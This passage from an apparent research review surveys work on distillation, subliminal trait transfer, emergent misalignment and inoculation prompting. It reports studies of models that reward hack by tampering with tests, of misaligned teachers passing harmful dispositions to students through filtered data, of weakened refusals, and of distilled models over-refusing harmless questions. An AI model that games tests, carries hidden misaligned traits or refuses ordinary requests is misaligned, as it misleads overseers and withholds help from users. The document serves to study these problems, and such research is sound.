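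Part of the problem came from o1-mini's replies. An automated judge classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of sensitive history. A capable model can tell how far to go in such a discussion, but a student trained only on the finished text may learn that dangerous subjects are acceptable to discuss without learning where o1-mini would have stopped.

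When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary cases, two of the students gave harmful answers less often, though their reasoning still got worse. So distillation can pass on refusals to some extent, but only if the person distilling the model wants them and filters the data carefully. A rival who wants coding skill has no reason to do this. Zhang and colleagues updated only about 0.5% of each student's weights, and more thorough training might have worked better or done more damage.

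### Other kinds of conduct

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with ordinary assistants from the same families. Some of the reasoning models were distilled from a stronger teacher. On a test of harmful requests, the safety score was 80% for the ordinary assistants and 20% for the distilled models, but the other results were mixed.

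| Measure | Ordinary assistants | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyping under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refusal of harmless questions about ethics | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Disclosure of private data after examples that encourage it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Disclosure of private data after examples of protecting it | 22.4% | 5.1% |

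The distilled models refused too few harmful requests and too many harmless ones, so the change wasn't a general increase or decrease in caution. They also stereotyped people more than twice as often, but were much better at protecting personal information, which suggests that distillation doesn't simply remove a model's good conduct.

Kini and colleagues suggest that models lose good habits when their answers move too far from those of the original assistant. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is higher when a trained model gives answers that were improbable under the original. On their toxicity prompts, a distilled model scored 357 and a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 346. But distilled models were on average 2.6 percentage points more toxic than the ordinary assistants, while models trained by reinforcement learning were 13.7 points more toxic. This comparison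 is rough, because the divergence scores come from single small models and the toxicity figures are averages over several. Still, it suggests that the total amount of change doesn't predict which habits will change.

The study compared finished models, none with more than 14 billion weights, so differences in their starting points or training data may explain some of the results. It also does not show that the distilled models learned these habits from their teacher. A student might stereotype people because its teacher did, or because training on mathematics weakened something it had learned earlier.

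Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used a better method for separating a teacher's influence from other effects of training. They trained over 4,000 models, mostly to classify images and sounds. Each student began with the same weights as its teacher had before training. They compared the students with models that learned the same task independently, and with a control group whose "teacher" gave every possible answer the same probability and so carried no information. They then calculated

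change in agreement = (student's agreement with the teacher) − (control's agreement with the teacher)

once for the cases that the teacher got right and once for those it got wrong.

When the students became noticeably more like their teachers, they copied the mistakes more than the correct answers. In one image test, agreement with the teacher rose by about 12 percentage points on its mistakes and by far less on its correct answers. The improvement in skill often didn't depend on the teacher. In the same test, the distilled students scored up to 64.4%, the independent models 64.0% and the uninformative control up to 65.7%. A developer could therefore see a student improve and wrongly conclude that it had learned the teacher's skill, when it had mainly copied some of the teacher's errors.

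Part of this imbalance may arise because agreement on correct answers has less room to rise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an independent model already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the cases the teacher gets right, but on only 30% of those it gets wrong. Distillation can then add at most five percentage points of agreement on the correct answers, but up to 70 on the mistakes. A larger rise in agreement on mistakes therefore doesn't by itself mean that mistakes are easier to learn.

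Mason-Williams and colleagues also altered a small text model to make a particular error, and found that its student learned the same error. This is closer to the problem of character, since a student could pick up a bad habit from a teacher's answers in the same way. Keeping only correct answers would remove many visible errors, but it wouldn't remove habits that leave the answers correct. The method relied on the teacher's full probabilities, which a rival collecting text from a commercial service may not have.

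None of these experiments used Claude as the teacher, and no student had more than about 14 billion weights. Anthropic could test its own claim without help from the companies it accuses. It could train one copy of an open-weight base model on Claude's coding answers and another on coding answers written by people, then give both the same training as assistants. If the copy trained on Claude's answers refused fewer harmful requests, distillation would be the cause. If both copies refused equally often, the safety of a distilled model would depend mainly on whether its developer trained it to refuse.

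## Traits that pass from teacher to student without being taught

A developer who wants a student model to learn a teacher model's skills but not its bad habits can filter out the answers that show those habits and train the student on the rest. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that the student can still pick up a habit even when the remaining data have nothing to do with it.

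Researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in April 2026, students of GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite mentioned the same animals or trees 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference.

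The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code, and it extended beyond harmless preferences. When a misaligned teacher wrote the numbers, its students began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning, but the student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. This version is the closest to ordinary distillation. Tang and Yen's student models fit the same pattern, as they leaned towards their teacher's attitude to harm after training on correct science answers.

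Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits in the data by reading many examples and asking language models to classify them, but neither method reliably found any. The numbers also had no reliable effect on unrelated models. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano could pass its preference for an animal to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same earlier model. The signal therefore seems to depend on weights that the teacher and student share, since any capable student should have been able to learn from a general hint about the animal.

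### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Let θ be a model's weights and f(θ) its outputs on some set of prompts, written as a list of numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word. The teacher and student both start with weights θ₀. Training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, to θ₀ + Δ, and the student is then trained to imitate the teacher's outputs.

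1. When the change in weights is small, the outputs change roughly in proportion to it, so f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ. Here J is a table that gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight.
2. The student still has the weights θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by JΔ. Take half the squared length of this gap as the student's error.
3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the change would reduce the error. One step moves the student by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped and η is a small number that sets the step size.
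4. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the matching entries of Δ and δ and add up the products. The result is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative because it contains a squared length.

The prompts appear only through J, so the argument works for prompts about numbers as well as for prompts about owls.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (2, 1) and Δ = (3, −1). The teacher's output rises by 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If η is 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5). The product with Δ is 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the student has moved towards the teacher overall. But its second weight went up while the teacher's went down. If the teacher's liking for owls came only from lowering that weight, this step would have made the student like owls less. The theorem therefore guarantees progress on a trait only if Δ itself came from a small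 step of training towards that trait, because any movement along Δ then strengthens the trait, to a first approximation.

The proof also requires that Δ be small and that the student take a single small step. The change must affect the outputs too, since JΔ could be zero. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method and finds that the effect weakens when the student imitates only a few outputs. If the student starts from different weights, its own table J′ replaces Jᵀ in the third step, and the product with Δ can be negative. The gap between the two models' outputs then also includes every other difference between them, and these differences may obscure the trait.

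Another difficulty is that the owl students saw only the teacher's numbers, not the probabilities behind them. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) consider transfer unsurprising when a student learns from the full probabilities, but puzzling when it doesn't. A large sample of numbers approximates the probabilities, but training on it takes thousands of steps, and the theorem covers only one.

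*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines the later training steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. The teacher was trained to read digits using the ten outputs. The student started with the same weights and was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. It could then identify 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

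On 78% of steps, the student's training pointed slightly towards better digit reading. The average cosine between the two directions was under 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. They needed labelled digits to calculate which part to remove, so a developer who doesn't know which bad habit to look for can't use this method to prevent it. A milder method, which keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training, only reduced accuracy to 49%. The student acquired a skill, so subliminal learning can evidently carry capabilities as well as dispositions.

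How much of a trait passes from teacher to student depends partly on how a network organises what it has learned. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise digits and clothing, then made teachers by retraining these networks to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started as copies of the original networks and learned only to match the teachers' answers about digits. Convolutional students, whose design is common in image recognition, picked up almost none of the confusion. Small students of a simpler design confused the two items 41% as often as their teachers, and simulated quantum networks did so 95% as often. Among the simpler networks, wider ones picked up less of the confusion. A harmful change in one area may therefore have little effect on another if the network handles the two separately.

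### The dispute over low-rank training

Language models have far more weights than these networks, but the change that passes from teacher to student may be quite simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations by roughly the same vector whatever the prompt. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The student did pick it up when they added the vector to the teacher's activations in place of the instruction.

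On this account, the vector makes the model favour cats in a conversation about animals and also shifts its choice of numbers in arbitrary ways. A student built from the same model can predict the numbers better by learning the vector, and it acquires the preference for cats as a side effect. In another model, the vector that fits those numbers probably has nothing to do with cats. The theory predicted which preferences would not pass to students. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the original model's favourite animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

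Blank and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to them. The correction to each table of weights is the product of two thin tables, whose width, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. When they used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the preferences did not pass from teacher to student.

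*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this transfer of traits to the LoRA method of fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed best at LoRA rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student trained with Qwen's usual instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions were present and 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training.

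In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) replied that the comparison was unfair because Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. With a suitable rate for each rank, subliminal learning worked well at low ranks. It still failed at high ranks and in full fine-tuning with 10,000 examples, but succeeded when Feng supplied many more, up to a million for full fine-tuning. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times helped less than going through 25,800 different ones twice.

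Given Feng's results, "artefact" is too strong a word, though Feng, like Nief and colleagues, found that full fine-tuning on a small dataset has no visible effect. A million examples is also fewer than the number of exchanges in most of the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenged the supposed need for both LoRA and a common starting point. They mainly used a 160-million-weight model from Pythia, a family of small open models. A preference passed from teacher to student under full fine-tuning with the plainest form of gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective. It also passed between models that differed in their initial random weights, the order or content of their pretraining data, their size or their architecture.

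For each pairing, Tang and colleagues trained students under many settings and compared them with control students that learned from an unbiased model's numbers. They counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
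| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians cover only the runs that beat every control. For models with different initial weights and data order, the 0.8-point median therefore leaves out 81% of the runs, and the median over all runs would probably be lower. The remaining 19% is still good evidence that something passed from teacher to student, since chance would rarely have put more than about 2% of the runs above every control. A few of the gains were also large, up to 61.1 points. But the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that had made the students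 worse at predicting ordinary text.

These findings are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer under its assumptions but doesn't rule out transfer without one. But they weaken the practical rule that Cloud and colleagues drew after failing to find transfer between unlike models. Cloud and colleagues' experiments may have missed gains of a point or so, although they also used larger models that developers had already trained as assistants.

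Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies and built random sequences with the same frequencies. These sequences passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the real ones in three Pythia models, and 5% to 36% as much in four OLMo models. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect in larger assistants. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers, so only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from them. This can't be the whole explanation for Pythia, where the frequencies alone passed on so much of the preference.

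Transfer between models was more consistent when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probability for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. However, these probabilities cover words such as "bear", so the student receives some direct information about the preference even if no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left out animal names, much less passed, and almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

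### Topics, attitudes and refusals

A student can acquire something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 preferences at a time, within categories such as colours, animals and cities, and measured how the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers changed. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer.

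That percentage is lower than chance would produce. If the gains were random, one of the 29 other answers would gain more than the teacher's own trait about 97% of the time, so the trait did have an advantage. Better evidence that traits spill over is that related answers, such as shades of one colour, affected each other more than unrelated ones did in all 30 conditions that Zhao and Zhong tested. A test of only the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss much of the change.

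*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved something with teachers that hated it. Students of cat-loving teachers named the cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of cat-hating teachers did so in 39%. The original model did so in 8%. Only one of the three students of cat-hating teachers often named the cat as an animal it hated. The students had picked up the subject of cats, but mostly not the teacher's opinion of them. The teacher's opinion did make a large difference for the colour crimson. Students of crimson-loving teachers chose it as their favourite in 65% of answers, and students of crimson-hating teachers in 3%.

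If the same thing happened with more serious traits, a student of a teacher that hated lying might become preoccupied with lies without becoming more honest. But these teachers got their opinions from a short instruction that repeated the animal's name, which may have made the topic easier to learn than the attitude. A habit acquired through long training could pass to a student differently.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* tested a disposition that matters more for safety, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. It used steering to weaken refusals in two teachers, had them answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students from the same models on the answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered.

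| Steering strength | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The study calculates how much passed by dividing the student's increase by the teacher's. At the strongest setting, the Qwen student's rate rose by 54 points and its teacher's by 88, a ratio of 0.61. The ratio for Llama was 0.32. Qwen students became steadily less safe as their teachers did, but Llama students hardly changed until their teachers were answering nearly every harmful request. A developer who ran tests only with mildly damaged teachers might wrongly conclude that the damage does not pass to Llama students.

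Further training on harmless data can weaken refusals, but that doesn't explain these results, because students of the unaltered teachers stayed at 2% and 6%. Another possible explanation is that the teachers' ordinary prose openly showed their more compliant manner. The study didn't steer teachers in a random direction, so we can't tell whether any comparable disturbance would have had the same effect. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate.

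### How much of a character gets through

Filtering is least reliable when teacher and student come from the same starting model, as they may when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next. Cloud and colleagues warn that a teacher that games its tests could pass on the tendency through reasoning that looks harmless. There is no reason to think that Claude and Qwen share starting weights, so if a rival trains Qwen on Claude's answers, the student is more likely to learn Claude's habits from answers that openly display them than from ones that look harmless. A developer who suspects a teacher of hidden habits could therefore choose a student from an unrelated family, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce the risk without eliminating it.

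It is also hard to predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues had some success predicting transfer for animals, but *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect very brittle and says that no reliable prediction method exists yet. Testing the student afterwards can also miss a trait. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand training steps, even though the probability it gave the word was already rising. Its answers were drawn only from the more probable words, which did not yet include "cat".

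Inspecting the weights may work better. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in their students' weights into the words those changes favoured, and identified nearly every student's trait. But no single word would reveal a habit such as concealing a failed test.

Most of what passed in these experiments was a single preference, such as a favourite animal or a shade of green, and a favourite animal in a small model is far from a whole character. Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues consider their traits simplistic. A character also has to be stable, and the preference for wolves largely disappeared when Nief and colleagues removed the standing instructions. The misaligned students are stronger evidence that a character can pass, because they gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to their training. But if the persona selection model is right, the student could already play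 a malicious character, and a small influence from the teacher might have been enough to bring it out. To test whether a whole character can pass, researchers could give one teacher several unrelated habits, such as admitting failure, checking before it deletes files and flattering users. They could then train a student on the teacher's filtered mathematics and see which habits pass together and persist when the instructions change.

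## How training for a skill changes character, and the reverse

A model's character can also change through training on ordinary data, with no other model involved. A developer who trains a model on code, medicine or mathematics to improve one skill may find that it behaves differently in conversations about other subjects.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of responses were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since people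 tend to select questions that show an effect clearly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding. Training on secure code did not produce it.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that said it was for teaching, as in a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Because only the requests had changed, this is evidence that the code alone did not cause the misalignment.

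Training on insecure code teaches a bad habit along with any skill, so this experiment shows a narrow disposition becoming a broad one. Reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, is closer to what happens when a developer only wants a skill. For example, a model practising coding can discover by itself that tampering with a test lets faulty code pass. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of Anthropic's production training as evidence that reward hacking can also cause broad misalignment.

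Training a model to reason can affect its conduct even if nobody intends to include bad examples. *Safety Tax* (2025) concluded that models became less safe as they gained reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further studies with similar results, including one in which fine-tuning on worked reasoning severely damaged a model's safety. Helping a criminal who asks, as a model that no longer refuses will do, is different from emergent misalignment, in which a model may recommend a crime to somebody who only said he was bored.

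### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation comes from the persona selection model, in which bad training examples are evidence of a bad character that the AI then plays in every subject. A more mundane explanation is that training adjusts whatever weights help with the narrow task, some of which also affect unrelated behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training erodes earlier safety training.

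Nadaf tested the first two explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was the same, any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subjects and found that the directions of these differences overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. The directions therefore existed before any training on bad advice.

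Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the activations (5, 5) had a reading of 7 along the direction (3, 4). Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. Training on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned without this step and none with it. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%.

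Nadaf also did the reverse, adding the directions to the original model's activations without further training. Up to 45.4% of the model's answers became misaligned, while a random addition of the same size had no effect. These two experiments are causal evidence because Nadaf changed the activations, saw the behaviour change, and used random controls to rule out the disturbance itself as the cause.

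The experiments don't establish what the directions contain. Removing them also eliminated the narrow habit of giving bad advice, reducing its score from 0.902 to zero, so the model may have lost the ability to represent any bad character. A related experiment by Nadaf also suggests this. It tested how well a model could depict a competent villain on request, a skill that matters to a company selling its model to novelists. The score fell from 9.31 to 3.50 when Nadaf prevented training from changing a set of weights linked to misalignment, but was 9.56 when the same restriction was applied to random weights.

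Other findings in the study are correlational. Three models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. A measurement at the first step of training predicted how far the model's preferences would later move towards misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Both findings fit the idea that the model infers a character, but much of the second correlation came from questions on which the model's preferences moved easily under any training.

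Training on bad advice and code from four subjects made 26.9% of answers misaligned, while the same amount of harmless data, also from four subjects, made 1.0% misaligned. These results do not fit a simple version of the erosion account, in which any further training would do the damage. Broad malice needs bad examples, but refusals may wear away under almost any training, since small models in an experiment described earlier lost some of theirs after training on harmless instructions.

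The original teaching control did not reproduce the expected result in Nadaf's model. Insecure code led to misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, while code framed as teaching material, which should have produced less, led to it in 4.5% to 8.0%. Only a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, showed the expected difference, and it was small. Nadaf studied a single model, and cites work by Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein in which emergent misalignment largely failed to appear across open-weight models, so the size of the effect in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

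Removing the trait after training proved much harder than preventing it. Taking the directions out of the finished model's activations removed only 36% of the misalignment. Three attempts to remove the trait by editing the weights failed. After one of them, about 97% of the structure Nadaf had tried to remove had returned, and the usual dose was enough to bring the behaviour back.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

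If a developer could predict how far a bad habit would spread, a test in the subject of the training data might warn of trouble elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for such a rule. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice or to flatter in one subject, and measured the same behaviour in other subjects. The two rates followed the equation

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

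where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The number β, the slope, gives how strongly a rise in the trained subject carries over. In this example, α is −1 and β is 0.5 (both invented).

| Unsafe answers in the trained subject | Converted | After applying the equation | Predicted unsafe answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
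| 16% | −1 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 50% |

For each pair of subjects, the models fell close to one line, which explained at least 90% of the variation in the 14 pairs of the main comparison. It was harder to predict the results of a model that wasn't used to fit the line. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. There were also clear exceptions. For example, when training on sports advice spread to medical advice, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others were between 0.39 and 0.66.

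With most of the usual ways to restrain training, such as a lower learning rate or fewer passes through the data, the habit spread less only because the model had learned it less. Restricting training to the last three layers changed the slope of the line relating how much the habit spread to how much the model learned it. After training on medical advice, the slope for unsafe advice about home repairs was 0.37 when only the last three layers changed and 0.63 when only the first three did. Training the later layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 such comparisons.

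This is causal evidence that the choice of layers to train affects whether a trait spreads, though nobody yet knows why. Steering works best in the middle layers, so the layers where a trait is easiest to bring out are not simply the ones that make it spread. The method also failed to contain flattery, which appeared in every other subject about as often as in the trained one, whichever layers were changed. Because these models learned bad advice in the trained subject, the experiment did not test whether a developer could teach sound medicine through the last layers while keeping out a bad habit in the same data.

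### Asking for the bad behaviour

If a model's character changes because of what its training examples imply about their writer, a developer could give the examples an innocent explanation. Inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, does this by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples and leaving the request out when the model is used. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programs that cheated by returning only the answer a visible test expected. They added an instruction to each problem to write code that works on that test and fails on everything else. An assistant that follows this instruction isn't dishonest, so the examples don't have to imply a dishonest character.

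Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, explain the effect by how surprising the examples are to the model. If a model normally gives a harmful word a probability of 5%, but gives it 70% after an instruction to be malicious, the loss on that word (−log q, the measure used in distillation) falls from 3.00 to 0.36. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

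Researchers tested inoculation by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example in three datasets that had made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. The datasets contained insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Misalignment fell substantially for all three, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. Inoculation therefore separated the narrow behaviour from the broad misalignment, which Nadaf's removal of directions had failed to do.

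The effect depends on the instruction's meaning, since a similarly worded instruction that described writing code but didn't mention errors had no protective effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. When they included the instruction "You are Bob" during this training, the model picked up the capitals but much less of the Spanish. The method worked less well with Alice, whom they had taught the model to associate with capitals.

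In Wichers and colleagues' tests, none of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 model cheat, probably because it was a base model and did not follow instructions. Some still protected it well, which is harder to explain. They may have made cheating answers less surprising without making them likely enough to appear. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites a study that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed instruction during training. That can't be the main cause in Wichers and colleagues' tests, because unrelated instructions did much worse there.

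Wichers and colleagues tried the method on cheating in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery about mathematics and rudeness in online arguments. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases without much loss of skill. With two of the four instructions tested for code, the model became better at programming than it was before training, although every example it learned from showed cheating.

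However, the method depends on wording in ways that a developer might not guess. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Early results suggested that the protection weakens as training goes on. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked also became more willing to misbehave when asked, which could help criminals.

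Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found that the unwanted trait could also return under unrelated instructions, and that inoculation could interfere with learning the wanted one. When every example contains the same request, none shows the model good conduct without it. They therefore took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait, gave them ordinary instructions and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. In six experiments, models trained this way showed less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one than models trained with plain inoculation. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones brought back much of the unwanted trait, while the opposite mistake did little harm.

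Neither version deletes the trait. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could become broadly misaligned again when given a short instruction about the security of its code. Africa and Holmes tried to prevent users from triggering the trait. They created a new token (a unit of text) that no user can type, trained it to stand for the unwanted behaviour, and used it in place of the English request. After training, they removed the token from the model.

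They compared this with English inoculation that used the same clean examples, and with gradient routing, which directs what the model learns from bad examples into extra weights and then deletes those weights. The table gives their results for OLMo, an open-weight model, after training on programs that cheat.

| Method | Cheats without being asked | Cheats when asked in English | Writes correct code |
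|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 87.1% | 93.6% | Not reported |
| English request, with clean examples | 5.6% | 72.5% | 56.4% |
| Hidden token | 5.6% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| Gradient routing | 4.7% | 5.0% | 49.9% |

All three methods would have looked about equally safe in a test that never asked for cheating. When asked to cheat, the model with the English request still did so in most cases, compared with 40.1% for the original model. With the hidden token, the rate was only slightly above the original's, and the model lost almost no skill. Gradient routing brought the rate a little closer to the original's, but lowered the share of correct code by over five percentage points.

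The hidden token worked less well elsewhere. It failed against flattery about mathematics and against harassment, and OLMo lost some of the wanted trait in other tasks. The token also protects less against someone who holds the weights. Africa and Holmes used the weights to search for text that would bring dangerous advice back. They recovered nearly as much of it from a Gemma model as English inoculation would have allowed, about half as much from OLMo, and very little from Qwen. A company that keeps its model private could block such text, but someone who stole the weights would have no reason to block it.

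Developers already use inoculation despite these unsolved problems. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup against unwanted generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Using it as one protection among several, as Anthropic did, is therefore easier to defend than relying on it alone.

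### What a change of character costs in skill

Changing a model's manner can also make its answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained several families of model to be warmer and compared their error rates with those of the original versions. The warmer models were more likely to answer plain questions incorrectly, and the estimated effect was at least twice as large when the user had stated a belief.

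The second result probably reflects a disposition more than a lost skill. A warm model may know the right answer and still agree with the user, because contradicting people seems unkind. The errors on plain questions are harder to interpret. The extra training may have damaged some knowledge, or the model may have become less inclined to give answers that sound cold. A customer who uses the model as it comes gets wrong answers either way, but a tester could distinguish the two by asking the warm model the same questions with a strong reason to put accuracy first. If its score returned to the original level, the model would have kept the skill.

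Training for safety raises the same question. Researchers call its cost in other abilities the safety tax, or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning by the change

reasoning score after safety training − reasoning score before it

and counts a negative result as a tax. By this measure, the Llama student that Zhang and colleagues trained on o1-mini's refusals paid a tax of 7.8 percentage points in school mathematics.

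The definition attributes the whole drop to safety training, which may overstate its effect. Any further training can disturb what a model has learned, so a fair comparison needs a second copy that receives an equal amount of training on harmless material. Only the difference between the two copies' scores would be due to safety training. The score may also drop because the model's habits have changed, for example if it starts to refuse harmless problems or no longer reasons before answering.

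*Safety Tax* first trained models to reason and then trained them to be safe. The second stage restored safety but significantly lowered reasoning scores on three benchmarks. The paper tested two sets of safety examples, and the set that restored more safety also lowered reasoning more. *Safety Tax* therefore describes the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable. Two datasets are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the result applies to training in that order. A developer who mixed reasoning and safety examples from the start might get a different result.

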